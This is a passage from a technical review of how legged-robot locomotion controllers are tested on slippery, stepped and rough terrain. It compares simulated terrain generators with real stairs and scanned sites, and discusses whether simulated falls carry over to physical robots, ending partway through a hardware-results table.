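In *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments*, Angarola, Affonso and Becker (2025) built a 65-metre simulated track from 13 segments, including low-friction patches, steps and uneven ground. They compared one blind ANYmal policy trained on every terrain with a set of specialist policies, each trained on a single terrain. The robot received the terrain type from the simulator and switched to the matching specialist.

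Over five speeds, the specialists completed 77.6% of runs and the single policy 61.6%. The specialists did better at the slowest speed and the two fastest, while the single policy did slightly better at 1 and 1.5 metres per second. On oily floor alone, the specialist followed 77.9% of speed commands to within the looser of two error limits, compared with 47.1% for the single policy. On ordinary flat ground, the two were less than 2 points apart. The experiment does not separate the benefit of special training from the benefit of being told the floor is oily, and a real blind robot would not be told.

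A robot might be able to estimate friction with a camera. In *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation*, Prajapati, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate friction from colour images and passed the estimate to a model predictive controller. The controller used the lowest value among the patches of floor in view, so the robot could start moving more carefully before a foot reached the slippery part.

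In the test, a Unitree Go1 walked from rubber onto a whiteboard covered in cooking oil and back onto rubber. It slipped and failed with a fixed friction coefficient but stayed stable with the estimated one. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, so the test is a demonstration and doesn't establish a success rate.

Their simulated test was larger, with 1,000 episodes, but each episode had only one surface. The controller with a fixed friction coefficient of 0.5 stayed up in 79% of episodes, and the one with friction estimates stayed up in all of them. The network had already trained on all six kinds of surface, so the test was easier than recognising an unfamiliar spill.

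A policy can also recover from a slip it did not foresee. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), researchers ran a Spot robot over plexiglass plates covered with soap and water. The policy, which had trained with randomised friction, adapted to the sudden change and kept the robot upright even after a knee hit the ground. The paper does not report a trial count for this demonstration either.

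### When less grip helps

Gu, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *When to Waddle*, tested a two-legged robot 54 centimetres tall. They compared a gait that keeps the torso upright with a penguin-like gait that rolls the torso over the standing leg. They also moved weights in the torso to raise or lower the robot's centre of mass. They used two floors, a plastic sheet with a friction coefficient of 0.12 and a rubber floor with a coefficient of 0.45, and ran 10 to 20 trials of each combination.

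The table gives the average forward speed and the cost of transport, which is the energy used per unit of weight and distance.

| Torso and centre of mass | Speed on plastic (m/s) | Cost on plastic | Speed on rubber (m/s) | Cost on rubber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, low | 0.145 | 6.41 | 0.107 | 8.95 |
| Upright, high | 0.227 | 4.55 | 0.044 | 23.58 |
| Rolling, low | 0.199 | 5.14 | 0.108 | 7.85 |
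| Rolling, high | 0.261 | 3.56 | 0.043 | 24.58 |

All four versions walked faster on slippery plastic than on rubber. The rolling gait with a high centre of mass was the fastest on plastic and the slowest on rubber. Gu and colleagues suggest that a little sliding lets the curved feet follow the robot's fixed leg motion, while a grippy floor resists that motion.

They tuned the gaits by hand on the hardware and did not measure how often the robot fell. The legs also follow a fixed rhythm and do not react to a slip, so the reversal may not apply to a controller with feedback. Still, a program that only lowers friction could miss weaknesses that appear on ground with more grip.

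### A humanoid on slippery plastic

Yao and colleagues tested a policy that avoids spills on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The policy receives colour images as well as depth. They compared it with a policy that receives only depth and with a blind controller that a human expert steered. They tested each method five times on each of three floors: very slippery plastic flooring, rough wooden boards and a slippery waterproof plastic sheet. A run was clean if the robot didn't fall, touch a hazard or step outside the corridor.

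The policy with colour images had 8 clean runs out of 15, two on the plastic flooring and three on each of the other two floors. The blind controller had one. The depth-only policy had none, and in every trial it touched a hazard that did not appear in the elevation map. Five trials per floor are too few to compare the floors with each other, but the overall difference between the policies is probably real.

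The policy with colour images never fell, including in its ten trials on plastic, but ten trials without a fall are still compatible with a true fall rate of 26%. The plastic floors test uniform slipperiness, and Yao and colleagues do not give the floors' friction coefficients. The trials don't show what happens when the robot steps on a spill. The policy learned to treat spills as places it must not step, and Yao and colleagues leave the physics of slipping on them to future work.

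### Real floors and simulated ranges

The American tile standard ANSI A326.3 sets a minimum coefficient of friction of 0.42, measured wet, for level indoor floors that people will walk on when wet. The test slides a rubber pad over the floor, so the number applies to that pad, not a robot's foot. It also measures sliding friction, which is usually lower than the friction before sliding starts. The comparison with simulated values is therefore rough.

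Even so, a friction range that starts at 0.5, like the one Rudin and colleagues used, leaves out a floor that only just meets the standard and both floors that Gu and colleagues measured. At their standard level of disturbance, Yao and colleagues vary friction between 0.4 and 1.0, a range that includes the rubber floor but not a surface like the plastic sheet.

The friction range of 0.10 to 1.50 used by Rytz and colleagues includes all of these floors, but even at its full width, only 23% of draws fall below 0.42 and 1.4% fall at or below 0.12. About 71% are above 0.5, where Chen and colleagues found that the exact coefficient hardly changed their robot's path. A wide range can therefore leave a policy with little practice on the floors where friction matters most.

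### Searching for the worst place for a patch

Nobody seems to have published a search that chooses where to put slippery patches so that a robot falls. The eight terrain parameters of Gilewicz and colleagues do not include friction, and Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues name varying friction and stiffness as a future extension of their terrain search. *SafeMind* (2026) reports "mixed-adversarial" tests on a quadruped, but the term seems to describe rapid changes between uneven, slippery and soft ground, not a search for the worst arrangement. Angarola and colleagues built a track with slippery segments, but did not use a search to position them to cause falls.

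Such a search would need only six extra numbers for each elliptical patch: two for its centre, two for its size, one for its rotation and one for its friction coefficient. But placing patches at random would waste most of the runs. If a robot 40 centimetres wide walks straight along the middle of a terrain 8 metres wide, a square patch 30 centimetres across lies in its way only about 9% of the time. In the other runs it has no effect, so the score provides no information about how to improve the patch.

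The program could choose the patch's position with less computation by first running the robot once on a grippy floor, recording where each foot lands and how large the ratio of sideways to downward force becomes there. It would then try patches under the footfalls with the highest ratios, using the same starting state and random settings. This works because a controller that cannot see friction behaves the same with or without the patch until a foot touches it. It does not work for a controller with a colour camera if the simulator also shows the spill.

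A high ratio predicts a slip but not a fall, as the Spot on soapy plexiglass shows, so the program still has to simulate what follows. Limiting the patch's size and how low its friction coefficient can go would keep the test fair, because no controller can brake on a large sheet with almost no friction. If the robot falls, the tester could move the patch a few centimetres at a time and count how many positions also cause a fall. A spill that makes the robot fall only in one exact spot is much less concerning than one that does so anywhere within a stride.

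## Does the terrain found resemble real floors, stairs and outdoor ground?

The shapes that a terrain search produces are harder to justify as tests than an ordinary hazard such as an oil spill on a kitchen floor. The search maximises falls, penalties or regret, none of which depends on whether such ground exists. Any realism has to come from the generator, either through its limits or through the way it builds ground.

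Most of the generators described so far cannot produce an ordinary staircase. Nobody seems to have measured whether the roughness of the ground they produce resembles that of real ground.

### An ordinary staircase

The U.S. Access Board's *Guide to the ADA Accessibility Standards* gives the American accessibility rules for stairs on required exit routes. Each riser (the vertical face of a step) must be 4 to 7 inches (10.2 to 17.8 cm) high, and each tread (the part a foot lands on) must be at least 11 inches (27.9 cm) deep. All steps in a flight must have the same dimensions, and a tread may slope by at most 1 in 48, or about 1.2 degrees. Corada's *11B-504 Stairways*, a copy of California's rules, has the same limits.

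The table compares these limits with three sets of simulated stairs. The last column shows the climbing angle for the tallest riser and the shallowest tread.

| Stairs | Riser | Tread | Steepest flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rules | 10.2 to 17.8 cm | at least 27.9 cm | 32.5° |
| Gilewicz and colleagues, training, up | up to 5 cm | 15 to 60 cm | 18.4° |
| Gilewicz and colleagues, training, down | up to 8 cm | 15 to 60 cm | 28.1° |
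| Gilewicz and colleagues, held-out | 2 to 8 cm | 30 cm | 14.9° |
| Ntagkas and colleagues | up to 13 cm | 30 to 45 cm | 23.4° |

The figures for Gilewicz and colleagues are unscaled. They multiply every length by a size factor, which they set from the robot's standing pose and round to the nearest 0.1. A robot with a factor of 2.1 would face upward steps of up to 10.5 centimetres, just inside the American range for stair risers. Steps as high as the tallest legal riser would require a factor of about 3.6.

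But the size factor stretches the treads too, so the proportions of the steps never change. The steepest upward flight always rises 5 centimetres for every 15 centimetres of tread, an angle of 18.4 degrees. A real flight with the lowest legal riser and the shallowest legal tread, 27.9 centimetres, climbs at 20.1 degrees, so no size factor can produce an upward flight with treads of that depth and legal risers. The generator could use its slope parameter to match the overall climb of the steepest legal flight, but every tread would then tilt by 17 degrees.

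Downward flights come closer to real stairs. With a size factor of 1.8, the generator can produce steps that drop 14.4 centimetres on 27.9-centimetre treads. Flights are short, though, because the generator's height limit allows only three full-height steps down or six up at any size factor. By comparison, climbing 3 metres with 17.8-centimetre risers takes 17 steps.

The benchmark scales the ground to the robot's body, which makes sense for comparing training methods. But real stairs aren't scaled to the robot, so a success rate on scaled steps doesn't show whether a small robot can climb a real flight of stairs.

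Rudin and colleagues' hand-made grid does better on this check because its steps grow from 5 to 20 centimetres, which covers every legal riser height. Ntagkas and colleagues' stair tiles cover the lower part of the legal range.

The search by Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues produces the terrain least like a staircase, because smooth bumps are poorly suited to forming regular steps. The archive for Cassie almost certainly contains no ordinary stairs, so it can't show how well the controller handles them.

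The building rules don't apply to stairs outside required exit routes, and they exempt some others, such as aisle stairs in assembly areas. A flight with one tall step is therefore unlikely in a new public building but quite possible in an old house or on a garden path. A search could cover this hazard with five numbers: the riser height, the tread depth, the number of steps, which step is wrong and by how much. The first two would stay within the legal ranges, so every terrain the search found would be a plausible staircase with one fault.

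### Measuring rough ground

Researchers describe outdoor ground with statistics because no building code sets its dimensions. One statistic is relief, how much the height varies within a small window. Another is the distribution of step heights, which shows how often neighbouring points differ by 2, 10 or 30 centimetres.

Both depend on the distance over which one measures. A fuller description compares many distances at once. On much natural ground, the typical height difference between two points grows with the distance L between them roughly as

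Δh ∝ L^H

where H is between 0 and 1. Small values of H mean that much of the unevenness is already there at short distances. Fractal terrain models follow this rule by adding up waves of many lengths.

*Performance Characterization of a Point-Cloud-Based Path Planner in Off-Road Terrain* (2025) uses such a model to test a path planner, not a legged robot. Its terrain has a fractal coefficient D, and in the usual form of the model H = 3 − D. Doubling the distance then multiplies the typical height difference by 2^0.55, or 1.46, when D = 2.45, and by only 1.32 when D = 2.6. Earlier work with the same model found that raising D from 2.45 to 2.6 cut the success rate of straight-line paths from 75% to 50%.

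Two of the three terrains in that test have the same D, 2.45, and differ only in their random seed, so they are equally rough but have bumps in different places. A search for falls could likewise fix D at a value measured outdoors and change only the layout, for example by shifting individual waves.

The generators from earlier sections would fail such a check. The eight-parameter formula gives each terrain bumps of one wavelength and blocks of one size, while natural ground is uneven at all scales. The bumps in the search on Cassie are too wide to represent stones, roots or ruts.

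Measurements of real terrain are becoming available for comparison. Frey and colleagues point to the GrandTour dataset, which legged robots recorded in places ranging from city streets to forests and construction sites. They say such datasets are still much smaller and less varied than those for self-driving cars.

### Courses cut from a scanned site

Parameswaran and colleagues did measure their ground, but only the ground they used for testing. Their debris courses come from a scan of a real site, and a program laid out eight of them:

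1. It calculates the relief at every point, using a footprint of 0.4 metres, which is about the size of the robot.
2. It takes a target range of relief for each of four grades, from easy to very hard.
3. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, lays a route from a fixed starting point through ground in that range.
4. The program turns the path into waypoints and rejects any route whose measured relief falls outside the range.

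The table gives the range across the two routes in each grade. Only the roughest 5% of a route has relief above the 95th percentile.

| Grade | Length | Mean relief | 95th percentile of relief | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11.4–20.2 m | 12.8–14.4 cm | 27.5–29.5 cm | 26–32 cm |
| Medium | 10.4–15.4 m | 20.4–21.0 cm | 34.3–38.9 cm | 32–43 cm |
| Hard | 9.6–19.2 m | 29.0–30.3 cm | 45.9–50.3 cm | 58–76 cm |
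| Very hard | 13.7–17.8 m | 31.8–32.5 cm | 58.9–62.9 cm | 51–87 cm |

Even the easy routes contain a step of at least 26 centimetres, about 1.5 times the height of the tallest legal riser. The blocks in the eight-parameter benchmark differ in height by at most 12 centimetres before scaling, so a terrain made only of those blocks would have less relief everywhere than an easy debris route has on average.

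Mean relief is only a rough guide to difficulty. The hard and very hard grades differ by only about 2 centimetres in mean relief, yet the best method's success rate drops from 44.7% on hard to 11.4% on very hard. Their 95th percentiles differ by about 13 centimetres, which suggests that a few bad spots may determine whether most runs succeed. The evidence is weak, though, because each grade has only two routes.

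Relief also doesn't measure how regular the ground is. If relief is the difference in height between the highest and lowest points within 40 centimetres along the robot's path, a staircase with 17.8-centimetre risers and 27.9-centimetre treads has a mean relief of 17.8 × 40/27.9, or 25.5 centimetres. That puts an ordinary staircase between the medium and hard debris routes, even though each step can be predicted from the last, unlike the ground in rubble. A smooth 18-degree ramp has a relief of 13 centimetres, the same as an easy debris route.

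The measure does not work on the exposed-beam site, which has large gaps, narrow beams and disconnected regions. A pit 40 centimetres deep and a block 40 centimetres high have the same relief, but the robot has to step across the pit and climb the block. Parameswaran and colleagues therefore chose the beam routes without using the measure.

These courses are the closest any of the experiments come to real rough ground. However, the program picked routes to match a target relief, whereas a person steering a robot across a debris site would look for the easiest way through. The success rates therefore apply to the grades, not to the site as a whole.

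The same relief program would also run on the terrain that the language model wrote for training and on the archives from quality-diversity search. The comparison would take an afternoon and show whether generated terrain falls within the range of a real debris site, but nobody seems to have done it.

### Learning from elevation maps

In *Generating a Terrain-Robustness Benchmark for Legged Locomotion*, Zhang and Yang (2022) made an early attempt to search for terrain that stays close to real ground. They wanted a collection of terrains for testing and comparing finished controllers.

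The terrain generator is a conditional generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network, the generator, receives a few control points, each marking a peak or a pit, and fills in a complete height map. The other, the discriminator, receives height maps with their control points and predicts at every pixel whether the map is real. The generator is trained to produce maps that the discriminator classifies as real. The real examples come from elevation maps of the United States. A program finds the peaks and pits in these maps and hides about three quarters of them at random, so the generator learns to work from few points.

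The maps record one height about every 30 metres, and each training example is 225 points wide. Zhang and Yang treat the points as 2.5 centimetres apart, so a 5.6-metre patch for a robot has the shape of nearly 7 kilometres of landscape. They justify this scaling with the idea that terrain is fractal, meaning it looks similar at every scale.

The fractal rule above doesn't quite support that. If H is 0.55, typical slopes over a distance L are proportional to L^(−0.45), so they get steeper as the distance shrinks. Zhang and Yang shrink the ground 1,200-fold, and real ground at the smaller scale would be about 24 times steeper than an evenly shrunken map. To keep the terrain from looking flat, they stretch the heights to a maximum of 25 centimetres, so the pattern of ridges and hollows comes from nature but the steepness is a design choice. Different processes also shape the ground at each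 scale, with rivers and landslides shaping a valley over kilometres and stones, roots and footprints shaping a path. The blur that removes spikes from the network's output turns any sharp edge into a ramp about 6 centimetres wide.

### Choosing the hard ones

A second network, the sampler, chooses the control points. It starts with an empty patch and adds peaks or pits one at a time, each at one of 75 × 75 positions, until it stops or reaches 60 points. The sampler is a generative flow network, trained to produce each layout with probability proportional to its reward. It therefore proposes many different layouts and picks high-reward ones more often, whereas a learner that only maximised reward would settle on one.

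For hard terrain, the reward is about 10^(150β − 6), where β is a difficulty score. Raising β by 0.01 makes a layout about 32 times as likely. Layouts from the generator usually score between 0.02 and 0.05, and the trained sampler reached 0.08. The score is

β = 0.3 · σ(k) + 0.5 · k̄² + 0.2 · mean|h − h̄| / h₀

Here k is the slope angle as a fraction of 90 degrees, σ(k) is its standard deviation, k̄ is its mean, h is the height and h₀ is the maximum height.

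This formula scores terrain without reference to any robot. Zhang and Yang took it from earlier work on choosing safe footholds and used it in place of running real controllers. If h̄ is the mean over the whole patch, as the formula is written, a perfectly smooth ramp that rises 25 centimetres over 5.6 metres, a slope of under 3 degrees, scores 0.05. That would count as harder than most of the terrain the generator makes. The sampler finds terrain that is hard by this formula, and a tester would have to run a controller on it to learn whether it is hard for a robot.

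Zhang and Yang's evidence for realism is a set of photographs beside similar-looking generated terrains, which they describe as cherry-picked. They did not compare relief, step heights or roughness with measurements of real ground at the scale of a foot. Still, it is sensible to have one network limit the search to natural-looking shapes and a separate program search those shapes for difficult terrain. Replacing the difficulty formula with a robot's failure rate would make this a true adversarial search.

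### Terrain from words and pictures

*GenTe* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates terrain from a photograph or a written description, such as "a park with stairs and fitness equipment", instead of a map. A vision-language model, which reads both images and text, interprets the input, then calls functions from a library of terrain pieces and sets their parameters. To make a beach, for example, it combines flat ground and a few rocks with functions for wading and soft sand.

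Wan and colleagues trained two-legged robots on the basic pieces and kept the assembled scenes for testing. They also published a benchmark of 100 scenes, half generated from text and half from images, which people had reviewed for quality and accuracy. Reviewers are more likely to catch a missing river than a step that is 4 centimetres too low, because most dimensions are the model's own estimates.

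GenTe's main advance is in the physics. On sand, it adds two horizontal forces at the foot. Soil piling up in front of a foot that has sunk to depth z resists it with a force a·zⁿ, where a and n are constants from experiments. Friction builds up gradually as the foot slides a distance x:

F = μ · F_N · (1 − e^(−x/K))

where F_N is the downward force and K is a constant length. The foot has 63% of its grip after sliding a distance K, and 95% after 3K. On a hard floor, a foot can hold still until it reaches the friction limit. On this sand, it has to slip a little before it gets any grip at all.

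In water, the program adds drag, buoyancy and currents. The drag on a leg is ½ · C · ρ · A · v², where C is the drag coefficient, ρ the density of the water, A the area facing the flow and v the speed. A leg 10 centimetres thick and submerged to 30 centimetres has a facing area of 0.03 square metres, so at 1 metre per second and C = 1 the drag is 15 newtons. Wan and colleagues' formula for A gives the whole curved surface of the leg, which is π times as large, so it raises the drag to about 47 newtons. A robot that falls in this simulated stream might cross a real one, so a tester would need to correct the formula first.

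### Blocks that a laboratory can build

A third way to keep a test close to reality is to use ground that people can build. For *Robust control for multi-legged elongate robots in noisy environments*, Chong, He and colleagues (2025) built two stepfields to NIST standards. A stepfield is a grid of square blocks of different heights, meant to imitate rubble when testing search-and-rescue robots.

Their blocks are foam, 10 by 10 centimetres across and 0 to 12 centimetres high. They drew the number of blocks of each height from a bell curve cut off at those limits. They describe a field by its rugosity, the standard deviation of the heights divided by the width of a block. The two fields have rugosities of 0.17 and 0.32, so their heights typically vary by 1.7 and 3.2 centimetres around the average.

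The robots were centipede-like machines with up to 16 short legs. With point-like feet and no feedback, a 12-legged robot was much slower on the rougher ground. With C-shaped legs, which roll over edges, its speed on both stepfields was not significantly different from its speed on flat ground. Terrain with the same statistics can therefore be much harder for one robot than for another, depending on their feet.

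Stepfields are easy to reproduce in a laboratory or a simulator because the block size and height distribution fully specify them. They are less natural than they look, because each block's height is independent of its neighbours' heights, while high points on real ground tend to be next to other high points. The relief within any footprint is also limited to 12 centimetres, which is below the average on the easiest debris routes.

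A search could follow the recipe by keeping the same set of blocks and only swapping their positions. The distribution of heights would stay the same, and an engineer could rebuild the worst arrangement on a laboratory floor. Nobody seems to have tried this with a legged controller.

### Is a fall on odd ground worth fixing?

Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues concede that their search produces unrealistic terrain, but this matters less if a strange shape reveals a general fault. For example, Cassie tends to turn on a platform of one particular width. Planks, kerbs and walkways have widths too, and the fault doesn't obviously depend on the platform's rounded edges. The researchers' intended uses also include rescue work and underground inspection, where the ground follows no building code. A test limited to known ground would cover only places that somebody has already scanned or regulated.

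Some faults may never matter. Suppose a robot climbs 50 flights of stairs a day and falls on one flight in 1,000, or about once every 20 days. Suppose it also falls every time it crosses a ridge between two deep pits, but meets such a ridge only once in ten years. The stairs cause over 180 times as many falls, but a search that favours consistent failure still ranks the ridge first.

Testers can often find out whether a failure on unrealistic terrain is worth fixing by changing the terrain step by step towards something real. For example, they can replace a bell-shaped platform with a flat-topped beam of the same width, or lower the heights to match a kerb. If the robot still fails, the fault is worth fixing. If the failure disappears after a small change, it is probably specific to that one shape. This takes a few dozen simulated runs per terrain, far fewer than the search that found it.

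Another option is to keep the terrain fixed and search only over routes, as Liu and colleagues did for training. If the terrain were scanned from a real site, every failure would happen on a surface that exists, and the only doubt would be whether anyone would send the robot along that route.

Training needs less realism than testing. Parameswaran and colleagues trained policies on terrain generated by a language model, and these policies still performed best on the scanned debris site. A policy can learn to recover its balance on ground that it will never see again. Testing has the narrower purpose of showing whether the robot will fall in the places where it will work, and terrain that doesn't exist in those places gives only indirect evidence of that.

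### What rigid ground leaves out

Even a perfect copy of a site's shape omits hazards that can trip a robot. Frey and colleagues list soft ground, cluttered everyday surroundings and feet caught in vegetation among the situations that current simulators can't reproduce. They also mention loose stones and branches, which a robot has to recognise before it steps on them. A scan records where a slab of concrete lies, but not whether it tips when a foot lands on its edge. Crossing the simulated rubble of the debris site may therefore be easier for a policy than crossing the real rubble.

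Terrains in this literature that consist only of ground heights also omit features of real stairs. The U.S. Access Board allows the front edge of a tread to project up to 3.8 centimetres over the step below, and a riser to lean back under the tread by up to 30 degrees. A rising toe can catch under that edge, but a heightfield cannot represent an overhang. The rules also require handrails on both sides, 86 to 97 centimetres above the edges of the steps. These terrains leave out the handrails, although a humanoid's arms could reach them.

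The searches described so far also leave out moving objects. Their ground stays the same throughout a run, while on a real floor mats slide, doors swing and cables roll underfoot. A generator could include some of this movement by letting a few blocks move freely and adding each block's mass and position to the search. This would take more computation, because the simulator would have to calculate the motion of every loose block in each of its thousands of parallel copies.

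## Do simulated terrain failures carry over to physical robots?

Even when simulated terrain matches a real site to the centimetre, a test on it can give a false result, because the simulator may get the contact between foot and ground wrong. Nobody seems to have built terrain found by an adversarial search and counted a physical robot's falls on it. The evidence comes from reruns in a second simulator and from hardware trials, most of which concern how to train a policy.

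### How a search exploits the simulator

All simulators have errors. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review, traces them to the models of the robot's body, motors, sensors and ground contact, and to the numerical methods. Random testing runs into these errors only occasionally, but an adversarial search keeps any terrain that makes the robot fall, including those where a simulator error causes the fall. Suppose a real weakness causes a fall on one terrain in 10,000, and an error in simulated ground contact causes one on one terrain in 1,000. If the search is equally likely to find each of these terrains, about ten of every eleven falls it reports are caused by the contact error.

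Heightfields are a likely source of contact errors. According to *Height Fields (HField)*, a page in the manual for the simulator MotrixSim, MotrixSim treats a heightfield as a set of triangular prisms, and objects may penetrate the ground unless its base has some thickness. A foot landing hard on too thin a base could sink through ground that should be solid. According to the MuJoCo manual, that simulator has special collision routines for simple shapes such as boxes but uses a general-purpose one for heightfields. A tester can therefore rebuild a staircase from boxes and run the robot again. If the robot falls only on the heightfield version, the simulated ground is probably the cause.

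Simulated friction can be wrong even if the coefficient is right. By default, contacts in MuJoCo resist sliding but not twisting. A round foot that touches the floor at one point can pivot freely, while a real rubber foot flattens and resists the twist. A search that rewards turning errors could exploit this free pivoting, though a MuJoCo setting adds the missing resistance.

Feet getting trapped in sharp geometry is also a real hazard. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) includes a simulated debris course on which the robot has to keep its feet from getting stuck between pieces. But whether a foot comes free depends on the friction coefficient μ. A foot wedged between two walls that lean outwards at an angle α from the vertical can stay stuck through friction alone if tan α < μ. For walls at 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.36, so a foot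 that sticks at a simulated coefficient of 0.8 would come free from the same gap at 0.3.

Simulators can also miss failures that happen on physical robots. Learned controllers save energy by taking short steps and often put their feet on the nearest terrain edge, according to *Hiking in the Wild* (2026). This works in simulation because the contact physics is simplified, but real robots slip. A search in simulation would therefore record no fall. Some training methods penalise such steps. Extreme Parkour, for example, penalises contacts within 5 centimetres of an edge, according to *SABER* (2026). A tester could likewise count edge contacts as failures even when the simulated robot stays up.

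The check for impossible terrain has the same problem, because another policy's crossing shows only that the terrain is passable in the simulator. In *LoComposition* (2026), a quadruped policy trained without operating limits made progress over terrain by exploiting the simulator's dynamics, with motions that exceeded the hardware's limits. A tester should therefore count a crossing only if the simulated robot stays within the physical robot's limits throughout.

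### Rerunning in a second simulator

The easiest check is to rerun the same controller on the same terrain in a different simulator. If the first simulator's contact code caused the fall, the second probably won't reproduce it.

In *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a policy in the Isaac Lab simulator and reran it in a second one, MuJoCo. The policy makes a Unitree G1 humanoid copy human movements while adapting its steps to a height map. They tested walking, running, dancing, backflips and cartwheels on 11 hand-set terrains, with 30 trials of each combination, or 1,650 in all. The failure rate almost doubled, from 6.0% in Isaac Lab to 10.9% in MuJoCo.

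The totals don't show whether the same trials failed in both simulators, so a tester would need to compare the results terrain by terrain. MuJoCo added about 81 new failures if all 99 original ones recurred, and about 180 if none did. If the terrain came from a search, the failure rate might well drop in the second simulator, because the terrain would have been selected for causing falls in the first.

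For a perceptive controller, the rerun should also change the sensors. When Wang and colleagues delayed the height map by 200 milliseconds, completion dropped from 94.0% to 83.1%, a larger loss than from changing the simulator. *Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors* (2026) describes running the same humanoid policy in a second simulator, where the terrain heights come from a simulated depth camera and the robot's own mapping software. The noise in its training simulator is much simpler, a random error of 0.03 degrees in the angle of each sensor beam. That error moves a point measured 1 metre away by about half a millimetre, far less than a late or drifting map would.

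Rerunning terrains in a second simulator takes little computation. The archive that Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues built for Cassie has 930 terrains, so 20 runs on each would make 18,600 runs. At the speed of their original search, that would take under two and a half minutes, though the second simulator may be slower. Reruns cannot detect errors that both simulators share. For example, if both treat the ground as rigid, they can agree on a result that would be wrong on carpet or grass.

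### RoboGauge

*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboGauge, a standard test that runs policies in a second simulator, along with a blind policy for the Unitree Go2 quadruped. The policy was trained in Isaac Gym, and RoboGauge tests it in MuJoCo.

The test covers flat ground, waves, slopes up and down, stairs up and down, and blocks. Each type except flat ground has ten difficulty levels. Stairs, for example, go from 8 to 23 centimetres per step. The test repeats everything at nine friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0. Other randomised conditions include the robot's payload, motor delay and sensor noise. For each combination of terrain and randomised conditions, RoboGauge works as follows:

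1. It searches for the highest level L that the robot can cross. A level counts as passed if the robot reaches its goal in more than 80% of five runs, which means in all five.
2. At that level, it measures eight quantities, including speed error, motor power and how close the feet come to slipping. It scales each to between 0 and 1 and combines them into a quality score Q. Q is a geometric mean, so one very bad measurement pulls down the whole score.
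3. It computes the result as 0.09 · (L − 1) + 0.19 · Q.

A robot that crosses level 7 with a quality of 0.9 scores 0.711, slightly more than the 0.706 for one that crosses level 8 with a quality of 0.4. RoboGauge's final score is the average over all terrains and conditions. RoboGauge doesn't search for new terrain, but a tester could use its friction sweep to check whether a fall on terrain found by another method depends on a particular friction coefficient.

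To check the measurements against reality, Wu and colleagues recorded a physical Go2 with motion-capture cameras on flat ground and 10-centimetre stairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in measuring speed tracking was 0.056 for RoboGauge and 0.088 for the training simulator. RoboGauge's errors in the safety and motion-quality measures were about a third as large as the training simulator's. However, they chose a policy that had done well in training and badly on hardware, which tends to make the training simulator look inaccurate.

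The paper did not measure the match outdoors. The robot also walked on sand, ice, slopes and uneven ground with a reported success rate of 100%, but the paper does not give the number of trials.

The indoor robustness trials are more useful because they show whether RoboGauge ranks policies correctly. The table compares the new policy with three other training methods. The stairs were smooth tile with 15.5-centimetre steps and a friction coefficient of 0.38. The stair results are numbers of steps, not separate climbs.

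| Policy | RoboGauge score | Sideways pulls survived | Tile steps climbed | 30 cm obstacle crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | 0.671 | 18/20 | 85/85 | 17/20 |
| CTS | 0.579 | 11/20 | 18/85 | 0/20 |
| HIM | 0.538 | 8/20 | 24/85 | 0/20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 7/20 | 12/85 | 0/20 |

The order is the same for the pulls, and only CTS and HIM swap places on the stairs. This is decent evidence for the ranking, although it covers only four policies. The scores are a poor guide to the size of the real differences, since CTS scores 14% below the new policy but managed only about a fifth as many steps.

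### Predictive Safety Curricula

The best-counted hardware trials of a method that chooses training terrain come from ANYbotics. In September 2026, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues presented *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026). Their method, PSC, predicts where the robot is in danger and makes it train there more often:

1. At every control step, the program computes a safety cost. The cost rises if the trunk tilts more than 60 degrees, if part of a leg comes within 35 centimetres of the trunk's centre, or if a thigh or shank (lower leg) touches something.
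2. A critic learns to predict the total cost from each moment onwards. Each later step counts 1% less than the one before, so the next few seconds matter most. The critic outputs 32 numbers that describe the range of possible totals.
3. The program takes the average of the two highest numbers, then averages this over the whole run. The score of a terrain is the average over its latest 128 runs at the same difficulty and commanded speed.
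4. Higher-scoring terrain gets more training runs. To keep some variety, the program picks 30% of terrain at random and also favours terrain that it hasn't used recently.
5. The program also stores random events from earlier runs, such as a push or a low friction coefficient, and preferentially replays the ones from dangerous runs.

The upper tail, which averages only the two highest numbers, gives rare accidents more weight than the mean does. If all 32 numbers are 1, the mean and the upper tail are both 1. If 30 are 0 and two are 16, the mean is still 1 but the upper tail is 16.

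PSC changes only how often the robot trains on each terrain, starting once the ordinary terrain curriculum has reached its hardest level. The reward, the learning algorithm and the set of terrains stay the same.

#### Results in simulation

Ovinnikov and colleagues trained ANYmal D policies with six random seeds per method. A run failed if the trunk touched anything. At the middle of three difficulty settings, the policies failed in 4.81% of runs with PSC, 6.19% with learning-progress sampling, 7.71% with Prioritized Level Replay and 8.80% with the ordinary terrain curriculum. At the hardest setting, they failed in 6.69% of runs with PSC and 7.19% with learning-progress sampling.

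PSC's lead over learning progress is fairly uncertain. The gap of 1.4 points at the middle setting is less than two standard errors, given the spread between seeds. The lead also depends on using the upper tail of the predictions. Over six test conditions, PSC succeeded in 93.1% of runs and learning progress in about 92.3%, while a version of PSC that used the mean prediction succeeded in 90.4%.

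The critic ranks danger well. The 10% of moments with the highest predicted risk had 6.88 times the average rate of trunk collisions in the next two seconds, and included about 69% of all moments that came shortly before a collision. For thigh or shank contacts, the rate was 2.81 times the average. Most high-risk moments still passed without a collision, so the critic is better suited to deciding where to test than to predicting a particular fall.

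#### Results on hardware

In the first hardware trial, ANYmal D robots crossed an open step 25 centimetres high and 40 centimetres deep at a commanded speed of 0.7 metres per second. Each method had three policies from different seeds, and each policy made 100 crossings. People counted the contacts by marking them in recordings. The table gives averages per 100 crossings, with the standard deviation across the three policies.

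| | Ordinary curriculum | Learning progress | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings with shank contact | 25.7 ± 9.1 | 29.0 ± 5.3 | 10.7 ± 4.9 |
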